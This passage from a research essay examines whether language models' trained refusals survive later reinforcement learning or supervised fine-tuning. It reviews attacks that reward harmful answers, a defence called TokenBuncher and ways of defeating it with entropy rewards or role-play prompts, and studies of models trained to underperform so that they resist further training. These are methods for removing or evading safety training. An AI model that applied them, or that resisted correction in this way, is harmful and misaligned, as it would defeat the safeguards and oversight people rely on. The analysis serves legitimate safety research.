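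The percentages are the share of answers that the moderation model flagged as unsafe, which is not quite the compliance rate. If a model complied but its answer wasn't flagged, the answer counted as safe. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that the model still refused the other 55% of requests.

The result also doesn't depend on how GRPO compares answers. Feng and colleagues tried three other reinforcement learning methods, which ended with HarmBench scores between 42.75% and 52.00%. One of them, REINFORCE++, draws a single answer per request and compares it with answers to other requests, so it can't get stuck on a group of identical refusals.

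### Why sampling did not stop it

These models gave some harmful answers before training, so the two-answer calculation predicts that the sampling bottleneck will hardly matter. From a starting compliance rate of 7.75%, reaching 50% takes about 17 units of training under reward and 3.4 under demonstrations, compared with 10,017 and 10.2 from a starting rate of one in 10,000. Reward is still slower at 7.75%, but only by a factor of five.

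The shortage of mixed groups also mostly disappears. If the model gives a harmful answer 7.75% of the time, about 28% of groups of four answers contain at least one harmful answer. Over 4,000 requests, that makes about 1,100 groups in which GRPO can compare a harmful answer with a refusal. If the rate of harmful answers were one in 10,000, there would be fewer than two such groups.

These estimates assume that the model complies equally often with every request, and that its compliance rate on HarmBench also holds for the training requests. Both assumptions are doubtful. On XSTest, another set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 30% of the unsafe ones, so the rate depends heavily on the prompts and on how researchers count compliance.

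Data from Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) can be used to check the first assumption. Larsen sampled answers to 876 harmful requests from four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across all sampling settings, 81.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were refusals. If every request had the same 18.7% chance of getting an answer other than a refusal, five answers to one request would receive differing labels at least about 64% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the labels differed for only 22.8% of requests.

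So the model's compliance is concentrated on certain requests, and it refuses most of the others consistently. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, requests for copyrighted text received full compliance 45.9% of the time, while requests about self-harm received very stable answers. This leaves fewer useful groups, because more of them are all compliance or all refusal. If the 28% fell in the same proportion, about 10% of groups would be mixed, or roughly 400 of the 4,000. Even this may be too high, because some of the differences between labels came from the labelling itself. At a temperature of 0, when the model should repeat itself, 9.2% of requests still got differing labels.

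The reward was also graded, so even a group of four refusals usually led to some update, though not necessarily a useful one.

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) gives an example where partial credit seems to have helped. Cao trained three models with a similar reward, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 updates. For one request, Cao prints the model's answer at four points in training. The first was a plain refusal and scored 0. After ten updates the model still refused but added some harmless advice, such as contacting the network provider, and scored 2. By the twentieth update it was complying and scored 9.

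A reward that only distinguished compliance from refusal would have scored the second answer as a refusal. Here, rewarding that answer may have led towards full compliance by making the model more likely to keep writing after declining. One printed example can't establish that, and the model may instead have produced a fully compliant answer by chance between the tenth and twentieth updates. Repeating the training with a yes-or-no reward would show how much the partial answers contributed. Without that experiment, we can't tell whether the training in either paper relied mainly on answers that already complied or on answers that only came closer to complying.

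### Models that started near zero

Other models started with scores so low that we might expect the bottleneck to protect them. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, used a commercial training service to reward OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for harmful answers. A judge model rated its answers on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test | Average harm rating before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (the source of the training requests) | 5.34 | 53.00 |
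| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

These are average ratings, so 0.25 doesn't mean that the model complied with one request in 400. But it can't have given many harmful answers on the last two tests, where it changed most.

It didn't have to sample any answers to those requests during training, though, because the training requests came from BeaverTails, where its starting rating was higher. What it learned there carried over to the other two sets. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) likewise report that training the same model with very little data made it more permissive across many categories of harmful request not included in the training.

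The reward depended only on the final answer, but GPT-OSS-20B's private reasoning also changed. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, it went from planning a refusal to planning an answer. This fits the shard theorists' point that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

It is less certain why the learning should spread so far. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that different refusals have something in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a shared core, along with features specific to each category. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals made for safety reasons with those made because the model doesn't know the answer. It describes refusal as a "shared commitment" that takes a more specific form in the model's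 final layers. If training weakens the shared part on requests where the model sometimes complies, it should also weaken refusals of requests where the model never complies. This is an inference, since neither paper tested how reward-based training affects the shared part.

The two-answer calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Take an easier request, with which the model complies one time in five, and a harder one, with which it complies once in 10,000 tries. Rewarding compliance with the easier request until the model complies 99% of the time takes about 115 units and raises that request's score, s, by 6. Now suppose that some fraction of this increase carries over to the harder request:

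| Share that carries over | Compliance with the harder request afterwards | Further units under reward to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 |
| Half | about 1 in 500 | 515 |
| All | about 1 in 26 | 32 |

Nobody has measured what share carries over in these models, and it probably depends on how similar the requests are. But even if only half does, the training needed for the harder request falls by more than 90%.

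If this is right, a near-zero compliance rate on one request is weak evidence of how long the model will go on refusing it. That depends on whether the training includes any request that the model sometimes answers, and on how much of what it learns there carries over. The bottleneck would still protect a model that almost never answered any of the training requests, but not a firm refusal in a model whose refusals of similar requests were weak. An animal that is sure one place is dangerous can also learn from visits to similar places, but the bean players and beekeepers suggest that people often generalise towards more avoidance.

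Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that reward can also make a rare behaviour common without help from easier cases of this kind. They trained a Qwen model to make a target number from two playing cards. Its accuracy rose from near zero, when most answers received no reward, to 91.9%. Each group had 24 answers, so even at a 1% success rate, about a fifth of groups would contain a success. Card games are not refusals, but the example illustrates why reward can reinforce a behaviour that occurs rarely but not one that never occurs.

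Some models lost more of their refusals than others. In the same setting, about one request in five was harmful and the rest came from the card game. After this training, the harm ratings were 37.1 for a Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters, 13.9 for one with 4 billion and 11.2 for one with 8 billion. The largest model ended only about four points above a copy trained with the paper's defence, which suggests that most of its refusals survived. Without starting ratings for these models, we can't say how much each one changed, and longer training or a larger share of harmful requests might have removed more refusals. Still, the two larger models seem to have kept refusing most of the time, even though they could have been rewarded for complying.

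### Whether reward is more destructive than demonstrations

Huang and colleagues write that harmful reinforcement learning can compromise safety more severely than supervised fine-tuning. They base this claim on earlier papers, including those by Cao and by Feng and colleagues, because their own experiments don't compare the two methods.

Cao also calls reward-based attacks more dangerous than SFT attacks but reports no SFT runs to support this. Cao reasons partly that SFT attacks need thousands of examples, which is wrong, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten.

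Feng and colleagues found that GRPO beat the best SFT run in all six rows of their table, though the margins varied a good deal. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave 180 harmful answers out of 400 after GRPO and 176 after the most effective SFT, which is no real difference. On StrongREJECT, the gap for the same model was about ten percentage points. For Ministral-8B, it was about 13 points on both tests.

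The comparison also favours reward in one respect. GRPO trained the models to produce answers that a scoring model rated as harmful, and the tests then counted answers that another model rated as harmful. SFT trained them to imitate a fixed set of answers, whatever their quality. A model that imitated those answers perfectly could still score lower than one that had learned which answers get high harmfulness ratings. Better demonstrations might raise SFT's scores to match GRPO's.

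SFT and GRPO differ more clearly in what else they damaged. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 89.4%. It scored 49.4% after the SFT run that removed the most refusals, and 89.2% after GRPO. The gentlest SFT run kept the mathematics score at 87.6% but raised the HarmBench score only to 22.75%. GRPO probably does less damage because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas SFT pushes hardest on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. So the claim is fair if it means that reward can remove refusals and leave a more capable model. If "destructive" refers to the model as a whole, SFT did more harm.

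These results are consistent with the calculation in which demonstrations work about a thousand times faster than reward. That gap applies when a model starts by complying once in 10,000 tries, and these models complied far more often. Equal computing time is also only one basis for comparing the two methods. If both trained on the same number of answers, SFT might look much more efficient, given the effect of ten examples on Llama-2.

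### Compliance that pays

After Solomon's group turned off the shocks, a dog gained nothing by staying where it was, but in all of these experiments a harmful answer earned more reward than a refusal. They show that rewarding compliance can end refusals quickly, but they don't test what would happen if developers only stopped penalising compliance. In the two-answer model, nothing would change, even at a starting rate of 7.75%.

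People also avoid less when avoiding means giving up a reward. In the two experiments in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, participants could protect themselves from a shock, and they did so less once the experimenters offered a competing reward. Participants still strongly expected the shock. The reward changed their behavior before they had learned anything new about the danger, so a fall in avoidance under reward is poor evidence that the fear behind it has gone.

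Animals don't always respond this way. The hungry rats that returned to their platform after the shocks had ended gave up food to stand there. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* explains that habitual avoidance should persist whatever reward the animal forgoes. The rat experiment is the closest match in animals to what Feng and colleagues did, since in both cases the alternative was rewarded and the learner was free to choose. The rats went back to avoiding, at least for a time, whereas the models largely stopped refusing, which gives the fine-tuning argument some support that does not depend on supplied answers. But the rats had received real shocks and had a platform that had always kept them safe, while the models had been giving some harmful answers all along.

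## Refusals trained to leave almost nothing else to sample

Rewarding compliance quickly removed refusals from ordinary chat models, but those models had sometimes complied from the start. A harder test of the sampling bottleneck would be to take a model that gives almost the same answer to a harmful request every time and reward it for complying. Feng and colleagues built such models with TokenBuncher, a defence that is their paper's main subject. A developer would apply it before releasing a model, so that anyone who later tried to reward harmful answers would find almost none to reward.

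### How TokenBuncher works

The first part is further training with GRPO that rewards certainty. The model writes four answers to a harmful request, and the reward for each is minus the average entropy of its tokens. The highest possible reward is 0, for an answer the model was completely certain of. Training runs for 200 updates on requests from a set of 10,000, and the model's answers to such requests become less and less varied.

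This reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is harmful. If a model were more confident in its harmful answers than in its refusals, the harmful answers would earn a higher reward. The method relies on earlier safety training, which has already made refusal the usual response. Refusals also tend to be short and formulaic, which probably helps them earn a higher reward than harmful answers.

TokenBuncher makes the refusals a model already gives more uniform, rather than punishing compliance. If those refusals last, that isn't evidence about whether avoidance trained by penalties persists.

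The second part, the Token Noiser, addresses the alternatives to the refusal that remain after training for low entropy. That training makes them very improbable but leaves them in roughly the same order, with the opening of a harmful answer still more probable than nonsense. If reward later took probability away from the refusal, harmful words would gain it first. After the first eighth of the training, TokenBuncher therefore alternates between rewarding certainty and adding noise. The noise updates keep most of the probability on the chosen token and pull the probabilities of all the others towards random values. A model that loses its refusal should then produce gibberish instead of help.

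This makes sense in a defence but is awkward in an experiment on avoidance. Suppose somebody demolished the coffee shop while Susie was staying away from it. If she finally went back and found rubble, we couldn't learn anything about her fear from the fact that she didn't become a regular. To learn about the bottleneck, we need to know the effect of low entropy without the noise.

### A limit on learning from reward

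Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits how much a model can learn from rewards for its own answers:

size of the gradient ≤ C × √(average entropy of the answers)

Here C = L × (R + βκ). R is the largest reward or penalty that an answer can receive. β is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and κ is the largest change in any answer's log probability from that model. L is an upper limit on how strongly the model's parameters can affect its scores for different answers. The proof assumes that R, κ and L are all finite.

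Each sampled answer pushes the scores by the difference between the answer and the model's prediction, multiplied by the answer's reward minus the drift penalty. A nearly certain model almost always samples what it predicted, so this difference is usually close to zero. The average squared difference equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never more than the entropy. Taking the square root gives the bound.

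The bound is loose. In the two-answer model with a compliance rate of 0.0001, the entropy is about 0.001 and its square root is about 0.03. The gradient for a reward of 1 is 0.0001, which is about 300 times smaller than the bound if C is 1.

The limit also leaves several ways for a model to learn. The assumption about κ is reasonable early in training, but C can grow as the model drifts. The proof uses the entropy of a whole answer, whereas TokenBuncher lowers the average entropy per token. A 100-token answer with an average entropy of 0.001 per token has a total entropy of 0.1, whose square root is 0.32, so the limit is weaker for long answers. A small gradient also need not produce a small update, because the optimiser and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can both enlarge it.

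How much the rewards vary matters more directly than entropy. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers barely differ, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. Low entropy guarantees that rewards vary little, but the gradient can also vanish for a model that refuses in varied ways, if all its refusals earn the same reward.

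### Rewarding harmful answers

After protecting the three chat models, the researchers used each of four reinforcement learning methods to reward harmful answers for 100 updates. The protected models then gave unsafe answers to between 0% and 1.92% of the test requests, depending on the model, the method and the test. For the same models without protection, the range was 42.75% to 86.27%.

Stronger attacks changed little. The researchers tried a higher sampling temperature, groups of 8 or 16 answers instead of 4, and up to 500 updates, although this kind of training usually levels off after about 80. The temperature result is the most surprising, because a higher temperature makes rare answers much more common. Either compliance was still too rare to affect training, or the added randomness had spoiled the answers.

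Five hundred updates at 128 answers each also come to only 64,000 answers, in which a model that complied once in 10,000 tries would comply about six times. The refusals lasted much longer than ordinary ones, but we can't conclude that they would last indefinitely.

The protected models could still learn other things through reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen model improved at school mathematics about as steadily with TokenBuncher as without it.

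### When zero on a test is not low enough

Feng and colleagues first tried a simpler defence, which lowers the entropy of the model's answers to a fixed set of requests directly, without using it as a reward. They also tested RepNoise and CTRAP, two earlier defences against harmful SFT. The table shows the share of unsafe answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the 313 StrongREJECT requests:

| Defence | Before reward | After reward (lowest and highest of four methods) |
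|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75% | 69.97–79.87% |
| RepNoise | 1.92% | 66.45–84.98% |
| CTRAP | 0.00% | 55.59–76.68% |
| Entropy lowered directly | 0.00% | 42.49–64.98% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.00% | 0.00–1.28% |

The last three versions looked equally safe before the reward, but only one kept its refusals. Lowering entropy directly did little to protect the smaller Qwen model either. After GRPO, that model gave unsafe answers to 36.50% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 45.75% without protection. After two of the other methods, it did slightly worse than the unprotected model.

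The researchers found that some of the model's answers were already earning positive rewards in the first ten updates. The model still gave harmful answers to requests that the defence had not covered, and the reward reinforced those answers.

A score of zero does not rule this out. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would still have about a 4% chance of getting through all 313 without an unsafe answer. During training, it would give about one harmful answer in every update of 128 answers. A rate this low can be enough for GRPO to raise it sharply. Without protection, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to 0.96% of the StrongREJECT requests before GRPO and 78.91% after.

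Rewarding low entropy protected refusals of unfamiliar requests better than lowering entropy directly. Feng and colleagues argue that this is because reinforcement learning explores a wider range of answers, including unusual ones. Another possible reason is that the direct method makes the model more certain of whatever it has written, even a harmful answer, while the reward method compares four answers and favours the most certain one, which is usually a refusal.

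TokenBuncher has a milder form of the same weakness. The researchers attacked it with requests unlike those in its training. Misspellings and slang made little difference, but hiding the harmful request inside an invented scenario or a role-play raised the share of unsafe answers after reward to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence's training restored the protection. Like the bar-pressing rats, which needed only occasional lapses to find out that the shocks had stopped, the model lapsed occasionally, on kinds of requests that the defence's training had not covered.

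One result is harder to explain by the rarity of compliant answers. With TokenBuncher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.50% of HarmBench requests before training under reward and 11.50% afterward. Without protection, that share rose from 24.75% to 46.00%. In the two-answer model, if a language model complies 12.5% of the time, its refusals should disappear after about 11 units of training under reward, sooner than those of the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B.

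The average may be misleading, because compliance can be concentrated on certain requests, as it was in Larsen's data. TokenBuncher rewards certainty, so it could have made some of the model's compliance as fixed as its refusals. GRPO would then have had almost no groups with both compliance and refusals to learn from. Sampling each request many times would show whether this happened. If it did not, the noise is the more likely explanation.

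### Rare answers or spoiled ones

The protected Qwen2.5-7B's replies after the attack suggest that the noise badly degraded its output. One starts as a refusal and turns into half-words joined by underscores. Another is in broken Dutch, and a third is mostly strings of letters and digits. The moderation model counts all three as safe, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the model was still refusing in any ordinary sense.

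Fortunately, the researchers also tested a version without the noise. They attacked both versions in two ways, once with the usual reward for harmful answers and once with an additional reward for high entropy. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after each attack, along with its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test:

| What earned a reward | Noise in the defence | Unsafe on HarmBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT | GSM8K |
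|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No | 1.25% | 2.24% | 89.0% |
| Harm | Yes | 0.75% | 0.32% | 68.8% |
| Harm and high entropy | No | 44.75% | 71.88% | 87.8% |
| Harm and high entropy | Yes | 0.20% | 1.60% | 58.4% |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper for the sampling bottleneck. Nobody had scrambled the alternatives, and harmful answers earned more reward than refusals, but the model almost never gave them. Its mathematics score was almost the same as the original model's 89.4%, as we would expect if the reward had given it little to learn from.

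The second row looks safer but is less informative. Before the attack, the model with the full defence scored 87.6% on the same mathematics test, and the attack lowered its score by nearly 19 percentage points. Training must have changed this model considerably, so the full defence can't work only by leaving the reward with nothing to reinforce.

The third row shows that the refusals in the first row had persisted because the model's answers lacked variety. Once varied answers also earned a reward, the refusals largely disappeared, and the model kept its mathematical ability. It had been able to comply all along, and reward could still strengthen compliance once the model began to produce it. The paper reports even higher scores, 84.50% and 88.17%, for a similar attack without the noise, apparently on the smaller Qwen model.

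Nobody supplied a harmful answer in this attack. In the dog experiments, it would be closer to rewarding the dog for doing something different each time the buzzer sounded than to putting a sheet of glass in front of the barrier. The dog would eventually stay where it was.

A reward for variety probably succeeded where a reward for harm failed, despite starting from the same nearly fixed refusals, because it didn't depend on a rare event. Even two refusals differ slightly in entropy, which reflects how certain the model was of them. GRPO could therefore rank the answers from the first update, and its division by the standard deviation would have magnified small differences. The entropy bound also applies to this combined reward, so it evidently left enough room for the model to learn.

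These comparisons come from a defence designed to withstand reward for compliance. They show that a refusal *can* last through at least 100 updates when compliance is rewarded, but they don't make it likely that ordinary safety training produces such refusals. The unprotected models in the same paper are better evidence about ordinary training, and their refusals did not last.

### When supplied examples come first

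If these refusals persist because the model rarely samples anything else, training on supplied answers should overcome them. The entropy bound doesn't apply to SFT, and in the two-answer model, the gradient from a demonstration is largest when the model is nearly certain to refuse. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* finds that a short run of SFT before reinforcement learning is the most promising of the remedies it explores, and that examples for as few as 1% of the inputs can be enough.

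Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had already compared demonstrations with reward as ways to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration without the password often recovered most of the hidden ability. Reward alone also worked in many cases, but its success depended on how good the imitated answers were. It recovered most of the ability to write code, did worse in mathematics, where the weak model rarely found a correct solution, and failed when the model had learned to produce random text. The researchers warn that reward may work less well on real models, because their weak model had learned by imitating the strong one,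 which gave reward something to reinforce. The locked models had also learned to hide a skill, not to refuse requests, and they learned this from examples, without any penalty. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have since shown that models trained to underperform selectively can resist later training by reward.

Feng and colleagues trained a model protected by TokenBuncher on supplied harmful answers for varying lengths of time, then rewarded harmful answers as before. Harmful behaviour could now return, but the model also became worse at mathematics. They concede that supervised fine-tuning can still bring out harmful replies, though it weakens the model's abilities.

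Harmful answers returned, as the sampling account predicts. The damage is harder to interpret. It may come from the noise, which becomes more prominent as the refusal loses probability. But SFT on harmful answers also cut the mathematics score of the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B by as much as 46 points, so the examples alone could have caused much of the damage.

Another test in the paper seems to contradict the prediction, but its reward training also had almost no unsafe answers to reinforce. A model protected by both RepNoise and TokenBuncher was trained with SFT on harmful answers and then with reward, and it still gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2% of the test requests. RepNoise is a defence against SFT, and the model's scores were below 1% after SFT, before the reward training began, so the harmful examples had not made it comply.

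A cleaner test would train three copies of the model, using the version of TokenBuncher without the noise. The first would be trained on a few supplied answers and then with the reward, the second only on the supplied answers, and the third only with the reward. If only the first copy lost its refusals, we would know that the supplied answers had worked by giving the reward something to act on. If the second lost them just as quickly, the reward would have added little.

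## Refusals during later training on unrelated tasks

The people attacking TokenBuncher wanted to remove refusals, but most people who train a chat model further want something else, such as better mathematics, and their data may contain no harmful requests. Such training neither rewards nor penalises refusing, so it is the closest ordinary practice comes to the dog experiments after the shocks had stopped. Training that scored refusals and compliance equally would be closer still, but its gradient in the two-answer model is zero.

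The comparison is imperfect because Solomon's dogs kept hearing the buzzer, whereas a model trained only on mathematics has nothing to refuse until someone tests it after training.

### Harmless demonstrations

Qi and colleagues tried this with SFT in 2023. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. The table shows how often the models then gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating:

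| Model | Harmless data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These losses are much smaller than those after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but they were unintended. Larger weight updates generally made them worse. Adding 250 refusal examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

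Newer papers report the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to disrupt refusals. The researchers suspected that the damage came from a few examples that conflicted with the model's safety training, so they also trained on the 100 examples that conflicted with it least. This helped somewhat, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, though harmful data did more damage.

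Harmless demonstrations may weaken refusals because every example in Alpaca shows a request followed by help, and a habit of opening with help could spread to harmful requests. But a chat model already helps with nearly all harmless requests, so SFT teaches it little about whether to help. Much of the training update probably comes from the many words to which the model assigned low probability, since it did not write the answers itself. The resulting changes to its shared parameters can disturb refusals.

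*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) analyses why refusals learned from fixed, standard texts are fragile under later fine-tuning, and looks for the cause in the refusals themselves. If the cause is there, how long a refusal lasts may depend on its wording, whether or not a penalty helped to teach it.

### Rewards for harmless tasks

Training on a model's own answers seems to disturb its other behaviour much less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO, in which the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

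A method that teaches a model less may also disturb it less, so a fair comparison has to match what the models learned. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at equal success on the new task. Both GRPO and SFT improved the new skill, but GRPO left the old ones almost unchanged while SFT weakened them, most sharply in mathematics. None of the six benchmarks tests refusals.

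In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three tasks, either with GRPO or with SFT on correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved.

| Model | Trained task | Gain, SFT | Gain, GRPO | Average loss elsewhere, SFT | Average loss elsewhere, GRPO |
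|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

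GRPO and SFT did not produce equal gains, but on the arithmetic puzzles GRPO improved both models far more than SFT did, without making them worse elsewhere. So GRPO's advantage can't simply come from the models having learned less.

The losses are averages over five other tests, and the paper gives no separate scores for the two that measure safety. A large loss of safety is possible, but the averages make it unlikely. If Llama's scores on both safety tests had fallen by 20 points after GRPO on the puzzles, its other three scores would have had to rise by about 14 points each to produce an average loss of −0.5.

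### Why a model's own answers keep it close to where it started

The usual explanation for this difference relies on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a new model P and the old model Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = average over answers sampled from P of (ln P(answer) − ln Q(answer))

The divergence is large if the new model often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given.

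Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time and by method C 0.1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. In the ideal case, rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the proportions among the right ones the same. The model then uses A about 75% of the time, B about 25% and C almost never, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.9. SFT on demonstrations that always use C can also produce a model that is always right, but its divergence is 6.9.

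Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first outcome is the closest possible. If we keep only a model's correct answers, the resulting probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the model of any that are always correct. Under some simplifying conditions, reward training ends there too. Their full explanation has four steps:

1. The model learns only from answers it already gives fairly often.
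2. Reward makes the correct ones more common at the expense of the others.
3. The model therefore reaches a solution near its starting point, even though many distant solutions would earn the same reward.
4. Because it has changed little on the new task, it also changes little on everything else.

The fourth step is an observation whose mechanism Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain. They measured the divergence on the new task, averaging over the starting model's answers instead of the new model's, and used it to predict how much the model forgot. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, and 71% in the language models.

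The experiment with images also tested the effect of closeness to the starting model separately from that of reward. When the researchers chose demonstrations that kept the solution as close as possible to the starting model, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on correct answers behaved much like GRPO, so penalties for wrong answers did not explain reinforcement learning's lower forgetting either.

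A penalty for drifting from the starting model could have produced the same effect, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. This matters in practice because recent recipes for models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave the penalty out, as Lambert notes.

But KL divergence doesn't fully explain forgetting. In two smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. They also ran SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training. By Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, such answers represent the closest possible solution, yet the smaller Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge this way. Perhaps it memorised the answers (at most five per question) and so moved away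 from the probabilities that had produced them. When the researchers had models write new answers before each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Evidently the answers have to come from something close to the current model, and the model's own answers from before training may not be close enough.

### What happened to refusals

For scores on harmful requests, the most direct evidence comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, and concluded that it preserves safety while SFT does not. The table shows some of their models' scores on a mathematics test and the share of harmful answers they gave to 1,000 requests from BeaverTails:

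| Starting model | Later training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward | 77.2% → 76.2% | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward | 81.6% → 82.2% | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 81.6% → 93.2% | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 81.6% → 91.6% | 9.9% → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | Reward | 64.6% → 78.2% | 26.1% → 28.2% |
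| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | Reward | 63.6% → 80.2% | 62.6% → 52.6% |

SFT did more damage, but it also taught the models much more. The two chat models trained with reward hardly improved at mathematics, so they unsurprisingly kept most of their refusals. The two base models improved a good deal without becoming much more harmful, but they had not been through the chat training that normally teaches refusals. None of these rows shows trained refusals surviving reward training that substantially improved a model's mathematics.

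CodeR1, a version of the 7B chat model trained with reward to write code, might be such a case. Its share of harmful answers rose only slightly, from 14.3% to 14.9%. But the paper reports no coding scores, so we can't tell how much the model had learned.

The claim that reward preserves safety also depends on averaging. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points across the reward-trained models and five sets of harmful requests. Much of that drop came from two copies of the mathematics base model, whose rates on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 52.6% and 38.0%. The BeaverTails rate rose in the other four models. It rose by 5.8 points for the 32B chat model, about four times the standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. On the four smaller sets, which contain 418 requests in total, the same model gave about 40 harmful answers before training and 39 after. Reward training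 therefore seems to have weakened this model's refusals slightly at most.

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety stays the same if an answer's safety is statistically independent of its success at the task. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each request separately. If that were true, training on mathematics could not affect responses to harmful requests under any method, including SFT. The losses in safety after SFT show that changes do spread between requests, and the proof doesn't establish how far they spread when training uses reward.

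### Reasoning models that became less safe

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report a much worse outcome. They tested reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The models these were built on gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After harmless training in mathematics, code or other reasoning, the rates were between 60% and 95%. (The rating scale ran from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 2, so mildly harmful answers counted too.)

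Many of these models had learned from demonstrations, in the case of s1.1 only about 1,000. But the UniReason and Nemotron models, which were trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning alone, also became less safe. This appears to contradict the idea that on-policy training leaves refusals in place.

In a substantial part of their harmful answers, the models first produced reasoning that justified complying, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. The models could still identify harmful requests. When the researchers asked them to classify the StrongREJECT requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

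In s1.1-7B, the researchers also measured patterns of internal activity linked to compliance and to identifying a request as harmful. Before the reasoning began, the compliance-related activity was already much stronger than in the original chat model. As the model generated excuses for the user, this activity strengthened further and the harm-related activity weakened. Artificially restoring the harm-related activity made the answers less harmful.

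The most obvious difference from the safer cases is that these models reason before answering. Earlier experiments found that much of a chat model's refusal lies in the first few words of its answer. A reasoning model first writes about the request, so it may be well past the point where the old refusal would have come before it refuses or complies. This would also help explain the results of Cho and colleagues. Both of their SFT models had learned from demonstrations to reason at length, so the damage could come from the new way of answering as much as from SFT.

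Learning to answer in this way may also move a model far from its starting point. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a learner trained with reinforcement learning kept its old behaviour when the new task was close to something it already did, but began to forget that behaviour when the new task was further away. Staying as close as possible to the starting model doesn't help much if every good solution is far from it.

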